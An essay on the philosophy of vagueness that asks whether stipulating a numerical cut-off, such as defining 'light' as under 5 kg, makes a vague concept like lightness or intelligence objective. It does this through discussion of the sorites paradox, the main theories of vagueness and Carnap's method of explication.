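# Can a numerical cut-off make a vague concept objective? Lightness, intelligence and thresholds set by fiat

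## The argument that a number makes a concept objective

Philosophers call words such as "light", "tall" and "intelligent" vague because they clearly apply to some things and clearly do not apply to others, but competent speakers hesitate or disagree about the cases in between. More information does not always settle these disagreements. Two people can agree that a bag weighs 6 kg and still disagree about whether it is light.

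One proposed remedy is to define the word with a number. If "light" means "weighs less than 5 kg", the 6 kg bag is not light, and anyone with a working scale can confirm it. The 5 kg mark is a cut-off, an exact value on a scale at which a word starts or stops applying. Adopting it is a stipulation, a decision to use a word in a stated way rather than a report of how people already use it. Cut-offs are also used with the IQ scores that bear on death-penalty cases in the United States, in the benchmarks that rank AI systems, and in laws that apply to an AI model once its training passes a certain amount of computation.

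Some people argue that stipulating a cut-off in this way makes a subjective matter objective, and that the same approach would work for intelligence. Whether they are right depends on what "subjective" and "objective" mean, and each word has several meanings.

### What "subjective" can mean

Someone who objects that calling the bag "light" is subjective may mean that the word is vague, that it depends on what the bag is compared with, that it reports the speaker's attitude, or that it carries a value judgement.

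Vague words have borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* counts only cases that no inquiry could settle, whether into the facts or into the word's meaning. Its example is a man 1.8 m tall. No measurement and no analysis of the word "tall" will establish whether he is tall, which is different from not knowing his height. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* draws the same distinction: two people who look at one object in the same light may differ over whether it is red, while two people who differ over whether a stadium holds at least so many spectators may just be bad at estimating. A scale can correct a bad estimate of an object's weight, but two people who have both read 6 kg can still disagree about whether the object is light.

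Sometimes two speakers seem to disagree only because they have different comparison classes in mind, meaning the groups against which they judge a thing. Six kilograms is heavy for a handbag but light for a packed suitcase. In *Two Kinds of Subjectivity* (2012), the linguist Christopher Kennedy takes up this point from the philosopher Mark Richard. In Kennedy's example, one speaker calls Carla rich by comparison with the bottom 99% of Americans, and another denies it by comparison with the top 1%. The dispute ends once they make their comparison classes clear, because neither has denied what the other asserted.

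Naming the comparison class does not always have this effect. Suppose both people mean "light for a suitcase". A 3 kg suitcase is plainly light and a 25 kg one plainly is not, but if they go through the weights in between 100 g at a time, no step seems to either of them to be the one where suitcases stop being light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" has borderline cases. Kennedy, again following Richard, adds that two people with the same comparison class can contradict each other about whether someone is heavy without either saying anything false, which linguists call faultless disagreement. According to *Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* (2021), competent speakers can differ over "tall" or "old" even when they know a person's exact height or age. A narrower class, such as "light for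 a cabin suitcase packed for two nights", shrinks the disputed range but does not eliminate it.

The linguistic evidence is mostly against the idea that "light", when applied to weight, reports the speaker's reaction as "tasty" does. Kennedy relies on two tests, the first of which uses comparatives. If Anna thinks the tripe is tastier than the haggis and Beatrice thinks the reverse, neither need be wrong, but if they disagree over whether Carla is heavier than David, one of them is wrong. The second test uses the verb "find", which in sentences like "I find this tasty" needs a word for a personal reaction. An airline clerk can tell a passenger that the airline "considers this bag heavy" and charge him for it, but it would be odd to say that the airline "finds" the bag heavy. "I find this cake heavy" is good English, but there "heavy" describes what the cake is like to eat, not what it weighs.

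Speakers' own bodies still affect how they use these words. In the experiment in *Subjectivity in gradable adjectives* (2018), people applied "tall" and "heavy" to human figures of various sizes. Taller participants required more height for "tall", and heavier participants required more weight for "heavy". The figures were people, so extending the result to bags is a guess, though strong people may well require more weight before they call a bag heavy. The comparative test is also less clear-cut than it seems. *Multidimensionality, Subjectivity and Scales* reports an experiment in which comparatives fell into three groups, objective, subjective and mixed, and subjective orderings were more common than earlier work had recognised.

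The remaining complaint concerns concepts that describe and evaluate at once, which Feldman (1994), in *Objectivity in Legal Judgment*, calls "blend concepts". Negligence is one of her examples, because calling conduct negligent describes it and also faults it. "Intelligent" seems to be more evaluative than "light", which carries little evaluation in most uses. Icard, Claveau and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts*, list "intelligent" with "beautiful", "good" and "qualified" as adjectives that combine several dimensions, and they count such adjectives as markers of opinion.

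Kennedy's analysis of adjectives shows which of these complaints a number can answer. On that analysis "tall" combines a measurement with a standard:

x is tall if and only if height(x) > s

Here s is the height that counts as significant in the context. For "light" the inequality runs the other way:

x is light if and only if weight(x) < s

An object's weight is measurable. The comparison class, the vagueness and the speaker's sense of what is worth remarking on all come in through the standard, s. The proposal replaces s with 5 kg, which removes both the vagueness and the comparison class. But if a word reports a reaction, there is no measurement for the number to apply to. And if the standard included a value judgement, that judgement is now made in choosing 5 kg.

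The text-scoring program that Icard and colleagues describe works on a similar principle. It treats "tall" as vague, but a rule cancels the vagueness in "5 feet tall". They also ran it on ten statements from a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,035 Americans sorted news statements into fact and opinion. Pew classed the statement that ISIS lost a "significant" portion of its territory in 2017 as factual, but 30% of respondents called it an opinion. Icard and colleagues suggest that the word "significant" may be why. A percentage in its place would have removed that reason for doubt.

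### What "objective" can mean

On the simplest conception, a judgement is objective if it is true whatever anyone thinks. Feldman traces this idea to the popular understanding of science, in which objective judgements track a world independent of our practices, goals, values and beliefs. A bag's weight is independent in this way, but human practices make fraud and negligence what they are, so Feldman looks for a different conception of objectivity to use in law.

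People also call a judgement objective when all competent observers agree on it. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas calls this "concordant objectivity". Douglas (2013) points out its limits in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*. A whole group can share an illusion, or values that lead everyone to overlook the same thing, and somebody has to decide who counts as competent.

A result can also be objective because the procedure that produces it leaves no room for judgement, so everyone who follows it gets the same result. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice test with a fixed key. The procedure excludes the marker's idiosyncrasies, but its design still reflects values. Douglas notes that such procedures generally contain thresholds, and that whether those thresholds are appropriate is a value judgement. Whether 5 kg is the appropriate threshold is therefore a value judgement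 too.

Something can be objective in some of these three senses but not in others. If every scale at an airport reads 20% low, every clerk will record the 6 kg bag as 4.8 kg and pass it as light. The procedure has worked as designed and the clerks all agree, but the result is false. Conversely, stones had weights before anyone had a way of weighing them. Douglas distinguishes eight senses of "objective" and argues that none reduces to another. She leaves out independence from all human thought, because she sees no way to check for it in practice.

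Everyday definitions tend to combine the different senses of "objective". On the website Meaningness, for example, a meaning is objective to the extent that it is "independent of observer, broadly recognized, and publicly verifiable". A 5 kg rule is easy to verify and could become widely recognised, so a reader using that definition may not notice that independence from the observer is a separate matter. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014) is more demanding in one respect, because it requires claims and methods to be free of particular perspectives, value commitments, community bias and personal interests. An airline might pick a low cut-off to profit from excess-baggage fees, and that cut-off would fail this test however precise it was.

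### Dasgupta on truth and fit

A judgement can pass all three tests and still use a concept that nobody has good reason to use. In *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, Dasgupta (2025) bases a rival account on this possibility.

He begins with the familiar idea that a subjective judgement depends on a point of view, which need not be a state of mind. For example, whether the salt is to the right of the pepper depends on where one sits. He then considers the off-side rule in football, which in simplified form says that a striker is off-side if she is closer to the opponents' goal than their second-last player when a teammate passes the ball. Whether she is off-side depends only on where the players are standing, not on the referee's tastes or opinions. Yet people invented the rule. The 1866 version referred to the third-last opponent, and no fact independent of human beings makes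 the present version better; people simply enjoy the game it produces.

Dasgupta therefore assesses judgements for truth and for what he calls fit, which is whether they use the right concepts. To show that these vary independently, he borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue". In Dasgupta's version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone first observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Geologists who sorted gemstones by grueness and replaced "emerald" with an equally strange category could report only truths, but they would still be doing something wrong. "The striker is off-side" is objective as to truth but subjective as to fit. "Electrons are negatively charged" is a candidate for objectivity in both respects, because electrons and charge are plausibly categories that existed in the world before anyone named them.

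Once we stipulate that "light" means "weighs less than 5 kg", "this bag is light" is like an off-side call, true or false under a rule that people chose. Let "light*" mean "weighs less than 7 kg". A 6 kg bag is light* but not light. Both statements are true whatever anyone thinks, and nothing about the bag favours one word over the other. If 5 kg is the better cut-off, that is because of how much people can comfortably lift, the shelves they use and the schedules they keep.

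Dasgupta's larger thesis is that objectivity includes an irreducible "ought". Some metaphysicians, among them David Lewis and Ted Sider, hold that a few properties are "natural", meaning that they mark the world's own divisions. Dasgupta replies that their view also needs the claim that it is right to think in terms of natural properties. But we can imagine a community that favours grue-like properties and calls it "gright" to think in terms of those. Their position is exactly parallel to ours, so only a basic normative fact that holds independently of both communities could settle which is right. Dasgupta does not believe in such facts, so he concludes that nothing is objective in the full sense.

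Many philosophers would resist that conclusion, most likely by disputing the step about rival notions of rightness, which Dasgupta himself says needs more defence than he gives it. The case of the bag does not depend on that conclusion. The distinction between truth and fit survives even if charge is one of the world's own divisions, since nobody supposes that 5 kg is. Dasgupta also leaves room for a weaker kind of objectivity, in which a judgement reflects the world rather than us, as we ordinarily distinguish the two. A stipulated cut-off can be objective in this weaker sense.

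### The argument in premises

The argument below is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one author. The closest published argument is in *The Scope and Limits of Scientific Objectivity* (2022), which defends an ideal of objectivity as "effectiveness", where a method is effective if one can follow it mechanically. On this view, science progresses when it turns subjective judgements about data and the testing of theories into automatic decision procedures. The paper is about scientific method, whereas the argument about lightness applies a similar idea to the meaning of a word.

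1. Whether a thing is light is subjective.
2. Weight is objective.
3. We may stipulate that "light" means "weighs less than 5 kg".
4. After that, whether a thing is light depends on its weight alone.
5. So lightness has become objective.
6. Intelligence can be treated in the same way.

The argument works only if premise 1 means that lightness is subjective because of something a number can replace, such as vagueness or a missing comparison class. If it means that lightness depends on attitudes or values, the rest of the argument does not address it.

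Premise 2 requires a quantity that is the same no matter who reads it. Small measurement errors matter only near the cut-off. This is the least disputable premise in the argument.

Premise 3 is undeniable if it means only that people may use words as they like. But the argument needs more than that, because its conclusion is about lightness, not a new property with the same name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim: a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, and listeners will take him to be using the word in a special way for a special purpose. However, one existing sense of "light" already involves a fixed standard. Merriam-Webster defines it as "containing less than the legal, standard, or usual weight" and gives a light coin as the example, so a mint that declares a coin light is using the word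 in an established sense.

Premise 4 has to rule out every other influence on the verdict. Given the stipulation, it does so almost by definition, though someone must still decide whether to weigh the bag full or empty. The premise also covers only how the word is applied once the cut-off exists, because where the cut-off lies depends on whoever chose it.

The conclusion in line 5 follows only if "objective" means what it did in premise 2 and "lightness" means what it did in premise 1. Lightness now has a mechanical test, and observers who accept the definition will agree on the results. The truth of the claim that a bag is light no longer depends on a point of view, but the concept's fit, in Dasgupta's terms, still does. The premises therefore don't support reading line 5 as a claim that the world itself divides light bags from the rest.

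Premise 6 has to supply an agreed order for intelligence, as weight does for lightness. Before anyone chose 5 kg as the cut-off, people could already put bags in order and prove one another wrong about which of two was lighter, so the cut-off only had to mark a point in an order that everyone accepted. *Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* notes that words like "smart" have no standard scale of measurement, and the more dimensions a word has, the more disagreement one should expect among competent speakers. If two people cannot agree which of two systems is more intelligent, they need a scale before they can use a cut-off, and the choice of scale may affect the result more than the choice of number.

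## Whether a vague word already has a boundary

The third premise of the argument lets us stipulate that "light" means "weighs less than 5 kg". The effect of doing so depends on whether "light" already had an exact boundary for 5 kg to match or miss. Philosophers mostly debate whether vague words have such boundaries by discussing the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap.

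### The sorites paradox

For bags, the paradox runs as follows.

1. A 1 kg bag is light.
2. If a bag is light, then a bag 0.1 kg heavier is light too.
3. So a 30 kg bag is light.

The first premise is plainly true and the conclusion is plainly false. The second premise also seems true, because 100 g is about the weight of a bar of soap, and nobody thinks that adding one to a light bag stops it from being light. But adding 290 of them to a 1 kg bag brings it to 30 kg.

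Most philosophers reject the second premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the logician George Boolos noticed that we have reason to reject it even without the paradox. In the case of bags, his point is that the premise implies "if a 1 kg bag is light, then a 30 kg bag is light", which nobody believes.

The trouble is what follows from rejecting it. In classical logic, if a rule does not hold at every step, there is a step at which it fails:

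It is not true that whenever a bag is light, a bag 0.1 kg heavier is also light.

Therefore, for some weight w, a w kg bag is light and a (w + 0.1) kg bag is not.

The same reasoning works with steps of a gram or a grain of sand, and smaller steps give a sharper boundary. Someone who only wanted to avoid calling a 30 kg suitcase light now seems committed to a cut-off.

According to *Shifting Sands* (Graff 2000), a solution should tell us whether this sharp boundary exists, why we cannot say where it is even when we know all the weights, and why the second premise was so convincing. These questions are easy for the stipulated word, because the second premise fails at the step from 4.9 kg to 5 kg and everyone who knows the definition knows that. The theories below give different answers for the ordinary word, and so differ on what the stipulation does to it.

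### A boundary nobody can find

Epistemicists think that a vague word has a sharp boundary and that its vagueness is our ignorance of where that boundary lies. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, has an argument for why we can't find out where it is.

Suppose the heaviest light bag in the series weighs 5.3 kg. Someone who judges it light is right only by luck, since he would also have judged the 5.4 kg bag light and been wrong. Knowing that a bag is light takes more than luck. It requires a margin for error, which means that slightly heavier bags must be light too. The 5.3 kg bag has no such margin, so nobody can know that it is light or identify it as the last light bag. Studying how people talk would not help much, because the boundary depends on the habits of a great many speakers. Williamson compares its location to the weather far in the future.

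On this theory, a stipulated cut-off almost certainly misses the true boundary. If the boundary is equally likely to fall at any of the fifty 0.1 kg steps between 3 kg and 8 kg, a guess has a 1 in 50 chance of being right. With 1 g steps, the chance is 1 in 5,000. Even a lucky guess would not be a discovery, since nobody could tell that it was correct. A wrong guess would reclassify some bags. For example, if the true boundary were just above 5.3 kg, adopting a 5 kg rule would change a 5.2 kg bag from light to not light.

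The obvious objection is that our loose and conflicting habits could not fix so exact a boundary. MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, complains that epistemicism makes the connection between use and meaning completely opaque, since we cannot have intended to draw a line whose position we don't know. Epistemicists reply that much of a word's meaning is set by default, not by anyone's decision. According to Williamson, if nothing makes "this bag is light" true, then it is false. Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, argues that much of the resistance to epistemicism comes from assuming that every truth must be one we can know.

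Epistemicists also have an argument from betting. If someone bets, for each weight in turn, that the boundary is not there, he must lose one of the bets, because the series goes from light bags to bags that aren't light. So he should give each weight a small probability of being the boundary. But this follows only if the change happens at a single step, which most opponents deny.

Others doubt Williamson's explanation of our ignorance. Machina and Deutsch argue in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error* (2002) that some forms of vagueness do not fit his model of inexact knowledge. Roy Sorensen, also an epistemicist, thinks we are ignorant because nothing in the world makes a borderline statement true or false. Williamson replies in *Knowledge within the margin for error* (2007) that Sorensen's criticism of him picks out the wrong margin-for-error principle. Graff objects that even if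 the margin for error explains why we can't find the boundary, it does not explain why we believed, of each step, that the boundary was not there.

### Many admissible boundaries

Supervaluationists think "light" has no hidden boundary, because nobody ever gave the word an exact meaning. It allows many sharpenings, exact meanings that respect the clear cases. A statement is true if it is true on all the sharpenings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If the allowed cut-offs run from 3 kg to 8 kg, "a 1 kg bag is light" is true and "a 6 kg bag is light" is neither true nor false. MacFarlane quotes David Lewis, who says that many regions with slightly different borders could count as the Australian outback, and that nobody has been foolish enough to try to enforce one of them as the official one.

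Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, reaches this approach through what he calls penumbral connections, which are logical relations between borderline statements. Suppose a 5.5 kg bag and a 6 kg bag are both borderline cases of "light". It is still certainly true that if the 6 kg bag is light, so is the 5.5 kg one. Fine argues that extended truth tables, which calculate the status of a compound statement from the status of its parts, give the wrong result here. Checking every sharpening gives the right one: the conditional is true on all of them, because no cut-off makes the heavier bag light and the lighter one not.

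Setting the cut-off for "light" at 5 kg picks one admissible sharpening of the word. A cut-off of 25 kg would not be admissible, because it would count plainly heavy bags as light. Within the admissible range, the meaning of "light" gives no reason to prefer 5 kg to 5.1 kg.

Awkwardly, the theory makes "there is a heaviest light bag" true, because there is one in the series on every sharpening. But it is a different bag on different sharpenings, so we cannot truly say of any particular bag that it is the heaviest light one. Supervaluationists tend to add that they do not mean there is really a sharp threshold, but then it is unclear what they mean by saying that there is a heaviest light bag.

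Fine defends the theory by arguing that no theory of vagueness fits all our intuitions and that this one fits best overall. He suggests that we don't notice that the second premise is false because the step at which it fails changes from one sharpening to another. Graff answers that this might explain why we don't see that the premise is false, but not why we think it is true.

Fine has since changed his mind. In work published in 2020 and discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that no bag is borderline taken by itself. Someone who has to judge the bags one after another must suspend judgement somewhere in the series, but not about any particular bag. The encyclopedia compares borderline status to the moving bubble in a spirit level. A stipulated cut-off removes borderline status from the series.

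### Degrees of truth

A third group of theorists let truth come in degrees between 0, for complete falsehood, and 1, for complete truth. Suppose that "this bag is light" is completely true up to 3 kg, completely false from 8 kg, and loses truth evenly in between. For a bag weighing w kg in that range,

degree of truth = (8 − w) / 5

Each extra 0.1 kg lowers the degree to which a bag is light by 0.02, and a 5 kg bag is light to degree 0.6. The second premise of the paradox is then nearly true at every step. Under a common rule, an "if… then" statement falls short of complete truth by the amount that its second half is less true than its first, so each step between 3 kg and 8 kg is true to degree 0.98. Over the fifty steps, the drops of 0.02 add up to 1. On this account, we accept the premise because we mistake "nearly true" for "true".

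Stipulating a cut-off means rounding these degrees to 1 or 0. The proposed rule rounds 0.62 up to 1 for a 4.9 kg bag and 0.6 down to 0 for a 5 kg bag. The halfway point is 5.5 kg, so the rule excludes some bags that are more light than not, such as one weighing 5.2 kg. A 5.5 kg cut-off would change no bag's degree by more than 0.5, while the 5 kg rule changes one by 0.6. So degree theorists, unlike supervaluationists, could object to 5 kg because another number distorts the word less.

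That objection depends on the degrees being right, and nothing in ordinary usage makes the degree of truth fall in a straight line from 3 kg to 8 kg rather than a curve. Mark Sainsbury complains that degree theorists have replaced one artificially sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between statements true to degree 0.6 and statements that are slightly truer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his complaint. MacFarlane adds that if speakers cannot coordinate on one cut-off, they are even less likely to coordinate on a whole graph of degrees.

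A degree theorist can reply that the numbers are a model. We can approximate a circle by a polygon with more and more sides without believing that circles have corners. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the case for 5.5 kg, since that figure came from the straight line we happened to draw.

### Degrees of truth or doubt about what the speaker meant

The figure of 0.6 could also be a probability. Critics and defenders of Bayesianism, the view that an ideal reasoner gives probabilities to statements that are each either true or false, disagree about this. Some critics say that most everyday statements can be more or less true, including "this bag is light" and even "this bag weighs 5 kg" when the scale reads 5.04. Defenders answer that the listener is just unsure which exact claim the speaker had in mind, so ordinary probability can deal with the case and the statement itself is not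 partly true.

The two readings can give the same number. If a listener thinks the speaker's cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 kg to 8 kg, the probability that it lies above 5 kg is 0.6. The readings give different results when we combine statements. In the usual logic of degrees, the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, the degree of "A or B" is the higher of the two degrees, and the degree of "A and B" is the lower.

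| Statement about a 5 kg bag | Degree of truth | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It is light | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| It is light or it is not light | 0.6 | 1 |
| It is light and it is not light | 0.4 | 0 |
| Of two identical 5 kg bags, the left one is light and the right one is not | 0.4 | 0 |

The probabilities are much easier to believe, because the speaker did not mean by "light" something that applies to one of two identical bags but not the other. Williamson (2016) makes a related objection to fuzzy logic, the standard logic of degrees, in which "either there is a heap or there isn't" is only half-true when "there is a heap" is half-true.

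But the probability reading assumes that the speaker meant something exact, and often she did not. If she asks a friend to bring a light bag and he asks whether 5.2 kg is all right, she may have no answer because the question had never occurred to her. A Bayesian can say that some uncertainty about her meaning would remain even if we knew every physical fact, but it is then hard to say what we are uncertain about. The critics' alternative, degrees of truth, is no better defined, since nobody has explained what would make a statement 60% true instead of 58% true.

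The probability reading therefore works well when the speaker has a definite but unstated meaning. If she replies "I meant under 5 kg", she is reporting that meaning, and the listener's uncertainty disappears. The reading works badly if she had not made up her mind, because her reply is then a decision, which will probably depend on what the bag is for.

### Standards that shift with purpose

Contextualists explain vagueness by changes in a word's standards between occasions, and sometimes between one sentence and the next. Graff (later cited as Delia Graff Fara) ties the standard to people's interests. She analyses "expensive" as "costs significantly more than is typical". By the same pattern, "light" means "weighs significantly less than is typical", where "typical" may mean usual, expected or needed. How big a difference counts as significant depends on what people want.

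The standard can change while the comparison class stays the same. Graff imagines a casting agent who needs someone to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair, and the next day Mikhail Gorbachev, who had a little. She can tell an actor on the first day that he is not bald and tell him on the second day that he is, even though she means bald for a man on both days.

Graff uses this to answer the paradox. When two things are very similar and we are attending to the similarity, our interests usually make it pointless to distinguish them. A cook who spills a few grains of coffee doesn't replace them, because the two amounts might as well be the same for making coffee. So when we compare a 5.2 kg bag with a 5.3 kg bag, either both are light or neither is. The boundary lies somewhere, but it "can never be where we are looking". The second premise seems true because each step is true while we examine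 it.

The boundary can fall between similar things when nobody is comparing them. In another of Graff's examples, a teacher divides her class into two basketball teams by height. Afterwards she can truly say that the tall children are on the first team, even though the shortest child on it is barely taller than the tallest child on the second.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that verdicts shift in this way. Diana Raffman and two psychologists had people classify items along a gradually changing series. As Raffman had predicted, people who had switched to a new category tended to stay in it when they went back along the series, so they classified some of the same items differently on the way back. This shows that people's judgements change, but not that the truth changes with them, which is what contextualists need.

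Defining "light" as under 5 kg gives a hiker and a removal firm the same standard, where they would otherwise use different ones. It also stops the boundary from shifting when we compare two similar weights. On Graff's account, when a 4.9 kg bag is compared with a 5 kg bag, "light" in its ordinary sense applies to both or to neither, whereas the stipulated sense applies only to the 4.9 kg bag.

Exact purposes are an exception. If someone wants enough coffee to tip a finely calibrated balance against a stack of coins, a single grain can matter, and Graff notes that no paradox arises. Similarly, if a shelf collapses under a load of 5 kg, "light enough for the shelf" has a cut-off at 5 kg that nobody had to stipulate.

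Jason Stanley uses the word "too" to object to contextualism. Someone can point along the row and say, "If that bag is light then that one is too, and if that one is too, then so is the next." The "too" requires "light" to have one meaning throughout, so the paradox returns and contextualists cannot explain it by a shift in meaning. Graff can reply to this objection because her account does not need the meaning to shift. "Light" can express the same property throughout, weighing significantly less than is typical, while a change in our interests changes which bags have it.

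MacFarlane thinks the account still requires too much of speakers. Someone who calls an apple large would have to mean that it is significantly larger than a particular norm, for a particular person's purposes, and her listeners would have to work out which norm and whose purposes. He doubts that speakers usually have anything so specific in mind.

### Proposing where to draw the line

MacFarlane's own theory starts from a speaker who has not decided where a word's boundary lies. He imagines a new worker in an apple-sorting plant. The apples pass on a belt marked with a millimetre grid, so the worker can see how big each one is. The supervisor points to an apple 84 mm across and says, "That's a large one." The worker learns how big an apple has to be to count as large in this plant, not how big this apple is. If he accepts what she says, he adopts a plan to call apples of that size or bigger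 "large".

MacFarlane calls this view expressivism. To call something large is to express a plan for using the word and to propose that others share it. He keeps most of Kennedy's analysis, on which a thing is large if its size reaches a standard s, but he denies that the context of the conversation settles s. Each fully detailed plan has its own value of s. A speaker who calls a 4 kg bag light rules out every plan on which a 4 kg bag is not light, but she leaves open whether a 5 kg bag is light.

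On this theory, people settle a little more of the line each time they call a bag light. Stipulating 5 kg is an extreme case of this because it settles the whole line at once. The second premise of the paradox seems true because we would reject almost any proposal to put the line in one exact place, and we usually have good reason to stay flexible. For example, a college admissions office that fixed an exact cut-off score before reading the applications might admit far too many students or separate applicants who are nearly equal.

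An exact line makes sense when every item needs a label, the labels have to be consistent, the workers can apply the test, and it is clear from the start which test will be useful. MacFarlane thinks the sorting plant could meet these conditions, and that the supervisor could reasonably declare 84 mm large and 83 mm medium. He also thinks "large" would keep its ordinary meaning there, though other philosophers deny this.

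We call vague statements true all the time, even though expressivism may seem to turn them into mere suggestions. Many of them also convey facts. If the supervisor says that most of the apples in the plant are large, someone who has never seen them learns something about their sizes.

MacFarlane answers by evaluating a statement against pairs, each combining a way the world might be with a detailed plan for using words. "Most of the apples are large" rules out the combination of a world in which most are under 80 mm and a plan to call apples large only above 80 mm, without necessarily ruling out either one alone. On any such pair, "it is true that the bag is light" holds exactly when "the bag is light" does, which preserves the usual logic. Someone who is sure that calling a bag light describes only the bag will still find the theory revisionary.

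It does explain why two people can agree that a bag weighs 6 kg and still disagree about whether it is light. Each is resisting the other's proposal about where to draw the line, and neither is mistaken about the bag.

### Borderline cases of borderline cases

Adding a category for unclear cases does not remove the paradox, because "clearly light" produces one just as "light" did. If bags under 3 kg are light, bags over 8 kg are not, and those in between are unclear, then a 1 kg bag is clearly light. But adding 0.1 kg never seems to turn a clearly light bag into an unclear one, so after enough additions a 30 kg bag is clearly light too. Blocking that conclusion requires a sharp line between the clearly light bags and the unclear ones, and 3 kg is no easier to defend as that line than 5 kg was as the original one. The new category therefore leaves two lines to defend instead of one, and a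 further category for bags that are not clearly unclear would add more.

A vague word can have borderline cases of being a borderline case, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Sainsbury's invented word "child*" lacks it. By definition, "child*" applies to everyone under sixteen and to nobody aged eighteen or over, and people of sixteen and seventeen are borderline. Many philosophers say that "child*" is not vague, because the edges of its borderline zone are sharp. Weatherson, in *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, defends the older definition, on which having borderline cases is enough to make a word vague, though he grants that intuition is against him about "child*". On either view, a three-way rule for bags would be more like "child*" than like "light".

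Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, and they point out that nobody talks about "borderline borderline cases". The usual reply is that people avoid the phrase because it is confusing, not because it is meaningless.

Higher-order vagueness is vagueness about where the borderline cases themselves begin and end. If it is real, it is a problem for most of the theories meant to avoid hidden boundaries. Supervaluationists have to say which cut-offs are admissible, and if 3 kg is admissible but 2.9 kg is not, that is a sharp line too. If the degree to which an object counts as light falls evenly from 3 kg to 8 kg, there are sharp lines where the fall starts and stops. Epistemicists find this encouraging, because if every theory has boundaries that nobody can locate, there seems to be little point in giving up classical logic to avoid them.

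MacFarlane thinks his own theory avoids this problem. Suppose the supervisor calls a particular apple small, the workers agree, and the apple turns out to measure 58 mm. Then the settled cases of "small" end at exactly 58 mm. The workers may not have known the figure, but it is clear that their agreement about this apple fixed it, and they could have found it with a ruler.

### What the theories have in common

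None of these theories implies that a 5 kg cut-off is a discovery about what "light" means. Epistemicism comes closest, since on that view an exact boundary exists, but nobody could ever know they had found it. On Graff's account, an exact purpose can supply an exact cut-off, but we would find that cut-off by examining the shelf or the balance, and it would change with the job.

The same is true of a more radical view, which Beall sets out in *Vague Intensions*. He supposes that the second premise is part of what a vague word means, so that vague words have no cut-offs and are never true of anything. He suggests that in daily life we use sharp words that look and sound the same, and he treats the other theories as rival accounts of how we get these sharp words. "Light" meaning "under 5 kg" could be one of them, and so could "light" meaning "under 6 kg".

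Someone who defends a 5 kg cut-off therefore has to defend it as a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we judge sharpenings of a vague word by how simple they are, how much existing usage they preserve and how useful they are, rather than by whether they are true.

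## Whether the sharpened word still means the same thing

The argument's conclusion is that lightness has become objective. This follows only if, under the third premise, we can define "light" as "weighs less than 5 kg" and still be talking about lightness. Roy Sorensen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, thinks a speaker who sharpens a word this way has started talking about something else.

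Sorensen gives the riddle of whether you decapitate a two-headed man if you cut off one of his heads. People rarely meet two-headed men, so they have never needed to decide whether "decapitate" means removing a head or making someone headless. A speaker could announce that it means removing a head, and answer yes. According to Sorensen, he would have answered a different question that merely sounds like the original. His listeners might miss the change if they thought he was just applying what he already knew about decapitation. Similarly, someone who says of a suitcase, "It isn't light, because light means under 5 kg," can seem to be reporting what the word means in English, even if he has just made the rule up.

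Sorensen contrasts vagueness with ambiguity, which a speaker can resolve by deciding what she means. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring or a young person, and she can choose either, but she can't choose "anyone under eighteen", because that is not one of the word's existing meanings. Similarly, a speaker who calls a bag "light" can decide that she means its weight and not its colour, but on Sorensen's view she can't decide that she literally means "under 5 kg". If she admits that she is departing from ordinary usage, she no longer has to defend the exact figure.

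Sorensen argues that speakers are not free to classify borderline cases either way, and his evidence is how they react on learning that a case is borderline. A writer who spells "judgment" without the first "e" takes nothing back when she learns that "judgement" is also correct. But someone who has called a ferry seaworthy should stop doing so when she learns that it is a borderline case. If classifying borderline cases were a permissible choice, as spelling is, she would have no reason to stop. The argument is more convincing for ferries than for bags. A traveller who learns that her suitcase is only borderline light may happily keep calling it light, which fits MacFarlane's view that she is proposing where to draw the line.

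Sorensen does not object to sharpening words for a purpose. He judges the sharpened definitions by their simplicity, usefulness and respect for existing usage, because nobody can find out whether they classify borderline cases correctly. Sometimes it is worth departing from existing usage, and reclassifying even clear cases, to get a better concept overall.

### Carnap's method of explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already built a method around similar considerations. He called it explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, the work begins with examples and informal explanations to pick out the use to be made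 exact. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact account of "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", but not in "true friend".

Carnap then assessed the new concept by four requirements. It should be similar enough to the old one to serve its intended uses. It should be exact, with clear rules for its use, where possible within a precise language such as mathematics. It should be fruitful, for example by helping scientists state laws or connecting with theories that already work well. And it should be simple, though simplicity matters only in choosing between concepts that meet the other requirements. Each requirement is a matter of degree, and Carnap did not offer the list as complete.

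Carnap's similarity requirement allows a sharpened concept to differ from the original, even in clear cases. The common-sense concept of a fish once clearly applied to whales, but biologists excluded them because a concept of fish without whales was more useful in their research. By Carnap's standards, then, reclassifying some bags is no great objection to a 5 kg rule. The rule is also exact and simple. Its weakness is fruitfulness, because no scientific law involves 5 kg and the rule serves no purpose until somebody has a use for the distinction.

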